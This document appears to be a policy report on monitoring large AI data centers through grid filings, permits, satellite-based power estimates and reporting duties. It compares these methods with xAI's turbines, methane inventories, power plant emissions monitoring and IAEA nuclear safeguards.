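Companies object, with some reason, that site-level reports would give rivals sensitive information. Monthly electricity figures for a self-built cluster could show when its owner installed new machines and how heavily it used them. McEntush points out that a company also has reason to use a code name before it buys land, because sellers raise their prices for a famous buyer. He adds that the case for code names weakens once officials have to vote on tax breaks for the project.

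A better reply is that the objection applies only to publication. A company can give its figures to an authority without giving them to a rival, and AB 1577 would have kept site-level data confidential for this reason. As with the EU database, the objection is much weaker for a site's location than for its energy use. Utah has shown that a state can publish each site's location and water withdrawals while protecting the operator's technical plans. For electricity, a state could similarly publish a site's owner and capacity once a year and keep its monthly consumption confidential.

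### How behind-the-meter power escapes the records

Some data centers use behind-the-meter power, which is generated on or next to the site and does not pass through the utility's meter. This can make a cluster look smaller in the records than it is, or keep it out of them entirely, whereas duplicate requests inflate the records.

A campus that generates part of its own power may still ask for a grid connection. Batch Zero lets it reduce the grid capacity it needs, so a 1,000-megawatt campus with 700 megawatts of its own generation might appear in ERCOT's study as needing 300. SB 6 is also unclear about campuses that want only a small connection. It applies its standards where the "total load at a single site" would exceed the threshold, but it describes a large load customer as one requesting an "interconnection" above that size. A 500-megawatt campus that asked for 50 megawatts from the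 grid would exceed the threshold by total load, but would presumably argue that the second passage exempts it.

SB 6 deals more directly with data centers that connect to existing power plants. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins. ERCOT then has 120 days to study it, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. The commission's rule *16 TAC §25.205* implements this procedure. The commission must post each decision on its website, without confidential details, which makes this procedure the most public part of the act.

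In May 2026 the commission approved such an arrangement for CyrusOne's 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County, according to McEntush. The campus must be able to cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. The notice requirement applies only to plants registered as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025, so a developer that builds a new plant for its own cluster does not have to file a notice.

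If the new plant and the data center have no grid connection, they generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though ERCOT says they may still have to register with the commission. Frontier developers could plausibly build this way, since Kern describes a plant that Chevron is planning for Microsoft as off-grid. Texas has issued permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. OpenAI's plant will supply up to 2,582 megawatts to Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County. Outsiders know this figure from an air permit, which the plant would need with or without a grid connection.

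Texas tied its disclosures to the grid connection, so they miss data centers that generate all their own power off the grid. Arizona's reports have the same weakness because they count connections. Utah's duty is based on water and explicitly covers data centers that generate their own power, so an operator cannot avoid it by leaving the grid. AB 1577 would have gone further by requiring disclosure of the electricity generated on site. For clusters that developers build for themselves, a duty on whoever operates the machines is more reliable than one that depends on how the machines are powered.

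Federal data might eventually fill some of the gaps between states. The federal Energy Information Administration has been working on a survey of data centers, and members of Congress have introduced bills on data centers and energy, including the DATA Act of 2026. A survey would help an overseer most if it asked each site for its installed IT power and its own power generation. However, statistical agencies often publish such answers only as totals, and no federal law yet requires owners to report a cluster's power or location.

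### The file on one cluster

Suppose an AI developer builds a 400-megawatt campus in Texas for its own use and takes all its power from the grid. The utility and ERCOT would have the site's location, proof of who controls the land, the requested megawatts, the financial security, and a note on whether the applicant had a similar request elsewhere in the state. If the project qualified in a batch study, they would also have its power allocation for each of six years. After connection, they would have a description of the backup generators if the generators could carry half the load. If the project was in the queue in August 2026, the answers to the governor's audit would add its ownership, finances and water use.

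An overseer with access to all of this could estimate the site's IT power at roughly 308 megawatts. The campus would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents if it were filled with H100s, or about 370,000 if it were filled with B200s. The disclosures SB 6 requires would not show which figure was closer. The overseer would also need permission from ERCOT or the commission to read the file, because neither was set up to share it with an AI regulator.

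In a state with no such law, the utility would know about the same 400 megawatts from its service contract, but no state authority would routinely receive the information. A utility commission could probably demand it from a company it regulates if it already knew which customer to ask about. The county would have building plans, possibly under a code name, and the environmental agency would have the application for the backup generators. An overseer would have to collect these documents from each office separately, much as an outside researcher would.

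## How complete and accurate estimates from satellite images and permits are

Epoch AI already collects such documents for its public database, which covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026. It cannot see the confidential files of utilities or grid operators, so it derives its figures from public evidence. Its entry for the Stargate campus in Abilene, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, shows how it does this.

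### One site from cleared land to published figure

Epoch AI already knew about Abilene from an older database it had compiled mainly from company disclosures and media reports. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to about May 31, 2024. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, at ten meters per pixel, but they are good enough to date land clearing, and they are free and frequent. Permit documents followed within months. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant on the site five months before Stargate was publicly announced.

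To estimate the power of a site, Epoch AI buys sharper images, at 30 centimeters per pixel or better, which are detailed enough to count individual fans. At Abilene they showed rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognized as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit and features such as the number and diameter of its fans, the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove. The rest is simple arithmetic:

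IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

For a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of cooling capacity closely matches one based on a permit. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

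For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147, which corresponds to the 103 megawatts of IT power that Crusoe had reported. The highest estimate is only 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement for such different methods. However, the estimates are not fully independent, because Crusoe disclosed both the power and the number of chips, so an estimate from the chip count also relies on Crusoe.

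Epoch AI then assigned each building about 50,000 Nvidia B200s, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. Where nobody has disclosed the chips, it assumes the types that the owner was probably buying one quarter earlier. This assumption can produce large errors. Epoch AI later cut its June 2026 estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site by three quarters, probably because it had first assumed chips faster than H20s.

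It was harder to tell when each building at Abilene started operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 24, 2026, but a month later Oracle said 200 megawatts were operational, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 103 each. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI assumed they would follow Building 3's construction schedule and added them on November 1, which raised the published figure to 824 megawatts. A quarter of the site's "current" IT power is therefore an extrapolation, and the latest satellite image in Epoch AI's entry dates from July.

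### How much of the world's AI capacity the database covers

The database covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of global AI computing capacity when Epoch AI launched it in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity. The November 2026 estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent, which is too wide to show whether coverage had grown since September.

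The interval is wide partly because nobody publishes the world total, and most chip companies don't disclose exactly how many accelerators they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type their reported revenue represents. It then assumes that chips go into operation about three months after they are sold. By its estimate, companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the sites in the database had 5.2 million in operation at the end of March 2026, or 26 percent. If the delay were typically six months, less capacity would have been operating worldwide in March, and the sites' share would have been larger.

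The 15 million H100-equivalents outside the database in March would be enough for almost 300 clusters at the threshold of the 2023 US order, counted at the 8-bit rate. The actual number of missing clusters must be much lower, because many of the chips are in smaller installations. Epoch AI also deliberately limits its coverage, with some exceptions, to data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and it gives priority to the largest. It believes that few sites are larger than the ones it has found, though it may have missed a large one outside the United States. Coverage is therefore probably higher than 45 percent for the very largest clusters and lower for clusters near the threshold.

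Researchers can miss small and obscure data centers because they usually start from a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Many sites below about 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

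The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that sites can be found from images alone. In its study, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. Smaller ones can occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial areas. The analyst considers automated searches mostly an idea for the future, since software would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

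A government could search more thoroughly than a research institute. New high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, a serious expense for volunteers but a trivial one for an intelligence agency. However, a converted factory with indoor chillers would still not look like a data center, no matter how many images the government bought.

### How close the power estimates come

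Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it publishes an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value should be between 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five. Across 99 sites, about 20 estimates would be off by more than a factor of 1.4, with no stated limit on how far off they could be.

The cooling model looks better than this in Epoch AI's own comparison, where its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. But the largest error was greater before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same references, so the comparison shows how well the model fits those sites and is weaker evidence of its accuracy at new ones. Epoch AI had a true cooling capacity to compare with in only two cases. The model was almost exactly right in both, which is encouraging,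 but the sample is very small.

There are physical reasons to expect larger errors. Manufacturers' data suggest that the same equipment could have anywhere from half to twice the cooling capacity the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. An image can't show how fast the fans turn, or whether the operator has filled the building, since a half-empty hall with all its chillers in place looks the same from above as a full one. The Federation of American Scientists' study gives Epoch AI's range for the first Colossus as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

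Epoch AI's researchers mistook the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts of power. They later learned that the fans were part of air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing air over a coil, so the same fans implied far less computing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts. Even after an allowance for cooling and other overheads, the original figure was about three times too high.

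The researchers became suspicious because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. A 40 percent error would not have looked absurd, so they might never have noticed it. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for the site. It now relies on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and the power needs of the chips Microsoft probably had available.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its computing capacity estimates for record-setting sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. For other sites it allows a factor of 1.5, because it has less public information about them and has researched them less. Estimates for a secretive owner's cluster would be at least as uncertain as those for these other sites.

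### What outsiders could not estimate without documents

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they revealed too little about the number, type and electricity use of chips. Epoch AI's method partly answers the objection about electricity but not the one about chips, and even its power estimates depend more on documents than one might expect of a method that uses satellite images.

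At Colossus 2, for example, the published figure of 946 megawatts of IT power is based on SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. The filing lists the number of processors and the power of each phase. The phases add up to 830 megawatts of server power, and Epoch AI's standard allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment brings the total to 946. Epoch AI had calculated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the power supply. Without the filing, an outsider could have estimated the site's power to within about 10 percent, but would have had to guess the number and type of chips.

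Substations can also indicate a site's power, but only if the capacity of a comparable substation is known. At the first Colossus, the local utility had published an aerial picture that gave the capacity of one planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' study inferred that another substation of roughly the same size could supply about as much, and a later statement from the utility supported this.

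Amazon's standard data centers can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so estimates of their power have to come from permits, company statements or comparisons with other sites. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Permits are most useful for estimating what a company has not built yet. An image of a cleared field doesn't show whether the owner plans two buildings or eight. A permit application may include the blueprints, but if it isn't online, outsiders have to wait until the foundations appear. Permits also go out of date when plans change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in Wisconsin in January 2025 and later replaced its original design for part of the campus with nine new buildings. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI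 pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene.

Start dates often come from the companies. Fairwater's first building in Wisconsin looked complete on January 28, 2026, but Epoch AI counts it as operational from April 16 because Microsoft gave that date in a post on X. Heat measurements could reduce this dependence, because a building that gives off a lot of heat is in use. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones, and in March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at 3.5 meters per pixel. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, buildings and other infrastructure would probably be visible at that resolution.

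If a developer built its own cluster, made no announcements and faced no public permit process, outsiders who found it could still follow its construction and estimate its power from visible cooling equipment. But they would have no chip count, no plans for later phases and no second source to check against for mistakes like the one at Fairwater.

### How soon outsiders see a site

Satellite archives make early detection look easier than it is. The time from the first land clearing to the start of operations was 16 months at Abilene, 33 months at the first building in Wisconsin and, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, 30 months at Microsoft's site near Atlanta. Colossus 2 took less than eight months, partly because it used an existing building. But Epoch AI reconstructed many of these dates afterward. Its database opened in November 2025, when Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta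 and Colossus 2 were already operating. To detect the construction early, an overseer would have needed to know which sites to watch.

The database also makes forecasts, and some from its launch can now be compared with later estimates. The first two rows refer to facility power.

| Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 reaches 1 gigawatt | February 2026 | June 2026 |
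| Stargate Abilene reaches 1 gigawatt | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin opens its first building | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin is complete | September 2027 | May 2028 |

All four dates moved later. Epoch AI had also expected Fairwater Atlanta to reach roughly 1 gigawatt in March 2026, but in July it estimated the site's IT power at 636 megawatts, which is about 890 megawatts of facility power even at the higher factor of 1.4. For an overseer who wants advance notice, a forecast that is too early is less harmful than one that is too late, because a delayed cluster leaves more time to act.

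SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction sites, published a larger test of completion dates in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* The test used a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that were due online by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts came online on time. For 12 of the projects, the reported date was earlier than SynMax's images suggested was physically possible, and 11 of those were late.

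That is better than assuming every project would be late, which would have been right for about half the capacity. But the test covered only 12 projects, and SynMax chose them and scored its own forecasts to promote a product. The test also measured only completion dates, so it provides no evidence about computing capacity. SynMax describes accuracy at its median forecast date as close to 50 percent, "exactly as probability theory predicts", but its table gives 66 percent of projects and 69 percent of gigawatts.

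In the same test, the September list missed about half of the data center capacity that came online by June 2026, less than ten months later. About 10 gigawatts opened, and 5.3 of those came from projects that entered the database only after the list was made. SynMax says its weekly monitoring eventually picked up most of these projects. The projects on the list averaged only 65 megawatts, so the result applies more to clusters near the old federal threshold than to the largest campuses.

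### How often the user stays unknown

In Epoch AI's June 2026 table, 17 of the 56 sites belong to Google and have no user listed, presumably because Google itself is the user. Of the other 39 sites, 11 have no named user. Microsoft owns two of these, the cloud company CoreWeave two and Oracle one, and the remaining six have no listed owner either. Every Meta and SpaceXAI site has a named user. Outsiders are therefore much better at identifying who uses a cluster when the developer owns it than when the developer rents it, largely because developers like to announce their own clusters.

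Some of the named users are also uncertain. Epoch AI describes OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users in its entries for the two Fairwater campuses, but the June table lists both companies without that qualification. Epoch AI also doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant of two more buildings under construction at the Atlanta campus.

The largest site without a named user is QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would become the world's largest AI data center in November 2027, with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders had estimated its size and schedule from images and documents more than a year ahead, but the table listed neither the chips' owner nor the developer that would use them.

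## What happened where declarations could be compared with observation

Epoch AI can seldom check an estimate against the owner's figures, because most owners have never had to declare any. Most evidence on how declarations compare with observation therefore comes from other fields, though one dispute concerns the power supply of two frontier clusters.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

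Soon after xAI announced the first Colossus in June 2024, it began installing gas turbines to run its chips until the site had a grid connection. This power was behind the meter, so the utility's records would not have shown it. But a gas plant of this size normally needs an air permit because its turbines pollute the air. In August, after residents reported the turbines, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposes the turbines, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits. There were none, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

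In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's datacenter from the air and counted 35, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, according to its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken on April 24 showed more than 30 in operation.

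xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, under which the turbines could run for 364 days without a permit, according to the local reporter Samuel Hardiman, in *XAI removing some turbines in next two months*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a speaker in a webinar who applied this argument to all 35. The health department also maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit. In May, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the site now had 150 megawatts of grid power and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready.

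xAI eventually removed 20 turbines and obtained a permit for the other 15 in July 2025. The center had threatened a lawsuit in June, but the outcome is so close to the chamber's May announcement that the threat may have changed little. In December the local air pollution board dismissed the center's appeal as moot.

xAI's application was thus correct about 15 turbines and silent about 20. The photographs corrected the count, but they would have misled anyone who used them to estimate the size of the cluster. The turbines could generate 422 megawatts, while Pilz and colleagues estimated that the whole site needed about 300.

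The same thing happened on a larger scale at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for Colossus 2. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The NAACP, which later sued, alleges that xAI installed the turbines between August and December. Neighbors began complaining about noise in November, which the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the first public sign that the turbines were running. So the regulator, which did not require a permit, knew of the plan about four months before the public noticed the plant.

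| 2026 | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Permanent turbines in the permit |
|---|---|---|
| February | 27 | 41 (applied for in January) |
| May | 33 | 41 (approved in March) |
| July | 59 | 41 |
| October | 69 | 41 |

The first two counts of temporary turbines come from Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the July count from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026), and the last from Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The 41 turbines in xAI's application were intended for a permanent plant and were separate from the 27 on the ground in February. An official who compared the two numbers that month might have wrongly concluded that xAI had declared more turbines than it had built. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI,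 la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026), the company, now called SpaceXAI, has promised to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, and the permanent plant's capacity is 1.2 gigawatts.

At Epoch AI's typical ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.2 gigawatts would support about 920 megawatts of computing equipment, close to the 946 megawatts Epoch AI derived for Colossus 2 from SpaceX's share filing. The match may be partly luck, since the campus could also draw power from the grid. Still, the permit application seems to have been a good guide to the cluster's eventual size, though it was useless as a record of the generators already running.

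The argument over the exemption is now in court. According to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits, and thermal drone footage later that month showed unpermitted turbines still running at Southaven. The NAACP sued in April. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center a matter of "paramount national security", but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also denied the company's own motion and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether the company is liable or must shut the turbines down. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked for permission to appeal on November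 30. Mississippi's regulator still says the turbines comply with state rules, and it recently let some of them run for five months beyond the usual 12.

The turbines stood outdoors, where anyone could count them from an aircraft, and xAI argued openly that it did not have to declare them. The case is therefore good evidence that an exemption can leave more than half of the relevant equipment out of an official file. Nobody has shown that xAI made a false declaration, so the case does little to show that a developer would lie about the number of chips in a building.

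### Methane from US oil and gas

Oil and gas facilities in the United States must report their greenhouse gas emissions to EPA if they emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. EPA also keeps a national inventory of emissions. For many types of equipment, it calculates an average from the companies' reports, such as the emissions of a typical well, and applies it nationwide, as EPA (2022) explains in a memo on possible changes to the method.

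*Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) is the latest large test of this inventory. The researchers analyzed 32 flights by a jet carrying a methane-measuring instrument about 12 kilometers up. Between June and October 2023, the flights covered parts of 12 basins that account for 70 percent of onshore oil and gas production in the contiguous United States. The researchers calculated how much methane each square kilometer was emitting from the methane in the air below the jet and a model of the winds.

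MacKay and colleagues found that oil and gas operations in these areas emitted 7.9 million metric tons of methane a year. EPA's inventory gives 1.6 million for the same areas, about a fifth as much. Measured emissions ranged from 1.3 times the inventory figure in the Barnett basin to 7.9 times in the Greater Green River basin. Each flight lasted only about two hours, always in daytime. The inventory was for 2020, but they think changes in emissions since then are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Their totals also agree well with most earlier measurements.

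The factor of five probably overstates the national shortfall. EPA's inventory places another 6.1 million tons outside the measured areas, in regions with only 30 percent of production. If that figure is right, the national total would be 14 million tons, 1.8 times the inventory's 7.7 million. If those regions instead emit as much per unit of production as the measured ones, the total would be about 11.3 million, or 1.5 times the inventory. Much of the fivefold gap could come from assigning emissions to the wrong regions. Such errors would matter more to an overseer of AI clusters, who needs to know what is at each site, than for a national climate target.

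This error can occur even when companies report honestly. Companies often calculate their emissions by multiplying the number of wells, valves or tanks by a standard emission factor, which is an average for equipment working normally. But most equipment leaks little, while a few faulty sites leak far more. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of sites cause a significant share of total emissions. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sites each emit one kilogram an hour and the other 50 each emit 100 kilograms, for a total of 5,950 kilograms an hour. If the standard factor comes from the ordinary sites, the reports will add up to only 1,000 kilograms an hour, even though every company has counted its equipment correctly and followed the instructions.

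The group argues that Congress recognized this problem when it ordered EPA to revise the reporting rules. According to EPA's *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*, the agency revised them in May 2024 but proposed in September 2025 to reconsider the reporting program. Outside measurements helped improve the reporting rules, but the government may now weaken them.

An owner of an AI cluster can count its chips from its own purchase records, so a declared chip count need not depend on typical values. A declared computing capacity might depend on them if the form let owners calculate it from floor space or a typical power ratio. Outside estimates of clusters also apply typical values to sites that may not be typical, and this caused Epoch AI's threefold overestimate at Microsoft's Fairwater campus.

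### Carbon dioxide from power plants

For American power plants, however, required reports were better than outside estimates. Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, most fossil-fuel plants with generators above 25 megawatts must measure their emissions. Coal plants use instruments in the chimney that continuously record gas concentrations and flow speed. Gas plants can measure the fuel they burn instead. Owners send the hourly data to EPA every quarter, and EPA publishes them for each plant.

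Owners have a reason to underreport their sulfur dioxide emissions, because they must hold an allowance for every ton. The rules make this difficult by requiring owners to check their instruments regularly, including against a separate reference measurement. If an instrument fails, the owner must fill the gap with a substitute value that rises the longer the failures last, so an owner who lets a monitor break will usually appear to pollute more.

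In *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space*, Nassar and colleagues (2017) estimated the carbon dioxide from several large coal plants using data from NASA's OCO-2 satellite. Their results for American plants were within 1 to 17 percent of the reported daily values, which is very good for a satellite that was not designed for the task. But the researchers judged their estimates against the owners' reports because the reports were the better data. The satellite covers only a narrow strip on each pass and can't measure through clouds, while the instruments in the plants' chimneys work every hour.

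The reports also have errors. Ackerman and Sundquist (2008) compared two federal datasets on power plant emissions in 2004, one based on the monitors and the other on reported fuel use. The national totals differed by only 3.5 percent, but the average difference for individual plants was about 17 percent. So even careful reporting rules may leave errors at individual sites that cancel out in the total.

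Unlike AI clusters, power plants are also already known to the authorities, because a plant that sells electricity must connect to the grid. The program therefore had little need to search for unknown plants. It would probably have missed xAI's turbines in Memphis, which averaged 12 megawatts each and supplied only their owner. The case shows how accurate declared data can be when the law requires a measurement and someone tests the instrument, but it provides little evidence about how complete declarations are.

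### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a government that wanted to hide an entire nuclear program. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none of it goes missing. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly during the 1980s to check its declared material, which was mainly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no diversion to weapons.

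After the Gulf War, a UN resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors much wider access. Within a few months they found that Iraq had been building a large program to enrich uranium for weapons, mostly with electromagnetic separators. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying this equipment away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had also done secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had not been checking.

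The IAEA's legal mandate already covered all nuclear material in a country, declared or not. In practice, its inspectors counted the declared material, which tested whether the declaration was correct. They had no good way to find undeclared material, so they could not test whether the declaration was complete. An inspectorate for AI clusters that visited only registered data centers would also be unable to tell whether the register was complete, however carefully it counted the chips.

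Outside observers did no better at the time. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, reports that American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list when the war began. Inspectors later identified more than 20. The United States had the world's best spy satellites but missed most of the program because images of an industrial building don't show what is inside. Inspectors needed access on the ground to understand the program.

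North Korea was the first test of a new approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had separated more, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores for nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect the sites in February 1993 but could not force North Korea to allow it. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Comparing the declaration with the samples and satellite images had exposed an inconsistency that none of them would have revealed alone.

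In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. It widened the declarations to include uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, every building on a nuclear site and general plans for the next ten years. Countries must also report exports of specified equipment, so the IAEA can compare the seller's report with the buyer's declarations.

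Inspectors also received more access. They can visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can visit other locations to resolve questions about whether a declaration is correct and complete, and can take dust samples to check for traces of enriched uranium. The IAEA combines the results with commercial satellite images, scientific papers and trade data. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force, but a country can refuse to sign one, and the protocol does not let inspectors search wherever they like.

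The IAEA also had to change when countries report. Under the old rules, a government normally had to provide design information on a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the board asked for this information as soon as a government decided to build. Iran had not accepted the new rule when an opposition group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant. BIS's draft rule had a similar weakness because it did not define "developing".

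### How an AI cluster compares

| | How visible it was | What the reporter gained by omission | Whether the authority could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's turbines | Outdoors and hot, easy to count from the air | Months of power before a permit | Yes, but regulators accepted the exemption |
| Oil and gas methane | Invisible to the eye, measurable from aircraft | Little, since the method itself produced low figures | Yes, but a visit can miss an occasional leak |
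| Power plant emissions | Plants obvious, gases measurable in the chimney | Savings on pollution allowances | Yes, with regular instrument tests |
| Iraq's enrichment program | Hidden inside ordinary-looking buildings | A chance to build nuclear weapons | Only declared locations, in practice, before 1991 |

A self-built cluster that needs a gigawatt of power is about as visible as xAI's turbines. A cluster near the threshold of the 2023 US order could fit into an existing building with about 42 megawatts of IT power. That would make it harder to detect, more like Iraq's separators, though its cooling and power supply would still leave signs outside. The chips are hidden in both cases, and unlike uranium, they leave no dust for an inspector to find.

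How much a company gains by leaving a cluster out of its report depends heavily on what happens after it reports. At Southaven, xAI could run its temporary turbines about seven months before regulators approved the permanent plant. A company that only had to register a cluster could keep building while the authority read the form, so it would gain much less by leaving the cluster out. If registration led to unannounced visits or limits on training, hiding a site would become more attractive, and the penalty would matter more. In the Southaven case, the civil penalties sought run to about 107,000 euros a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid, while the Defense Production Act allows a maximum fine of $10,000.

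BIS had broader inspection powers than the IAEA had in Iraq, but its draft rule did not use them, so they could not correct a false report. In Memphis, the turbines were in plain view and within the health department's jurisdiction, but the public learned how many there were from a law group's photographs.

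## Whether a reporting duty would give better data, and how reports could be checked

The case for making owners report their clusters depends on five claims:

- Owners know facts that outsiders must guess.
- A legal duty reaches sites that nobody has noticed.
- Reports can cover plans and users.
- The authority can read the reports and act on them.
- False or missing reports will probably come to light.

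No regime so far has tested all five, but there is enough evidence to judge each claim separately.

### Owners know what outsiders must guess

A cluster's owner knows how many accelerators it bought, their type and when it switched them on. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type and the number.

Owners can know the right figure and still report the wrong one. In the EU's first round of reporting, some operators may have confused watts with kilowatts. That mistake can make a declared figure a thousand times too high, which is far worse than an outside estimate that is 40 percent too high.

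A better form would prevent most of these mistakes. MIRI suggested asking for the type and number of chips, which an owner can copy from its invoices. Software could then compare the chips with the declared power. For example, 20,000 B200s need about 42 megawatts of IT power, so the software could reject an entry of 42,000 megawatts. However, no regime has asked for the type and number of chips on a form that outsiders can see.

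### A duty reaches sites that nobody has noticed

A legal reporting duty applies even to sites that have had no publicity, whereas outsiders normally need a lead, such as a newspaper article, before they can study a site. This matters most for clusters near the threshold of the 2023 order, which outsiders are most likely to miss.

A serious objection to relying on declarations is that inspectors who can't find hidden facilities would monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show" (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying international limits on AI and found that most existing hardware would come under control because someone had declared it.

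That is true of an owner who wants to hide a cluster, but it is less of a problem with a company that has not announced one. Such companies probably own most of the sites missing from public databases. They will not all report just because the law requires it, as the EU's 35 percent response rate shows. But when Texas projects risked losing their grid connections, 95 percent answered the state's survey.

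The same paper gives a reason to think that a reporting duty might add less than its supporters expect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if the owner does nothing to hide them. That is a fifth of the federal threshold for computing capacity. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs the cooling equipment of a much larger building. A small building with a row of cooling towers looks odd, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

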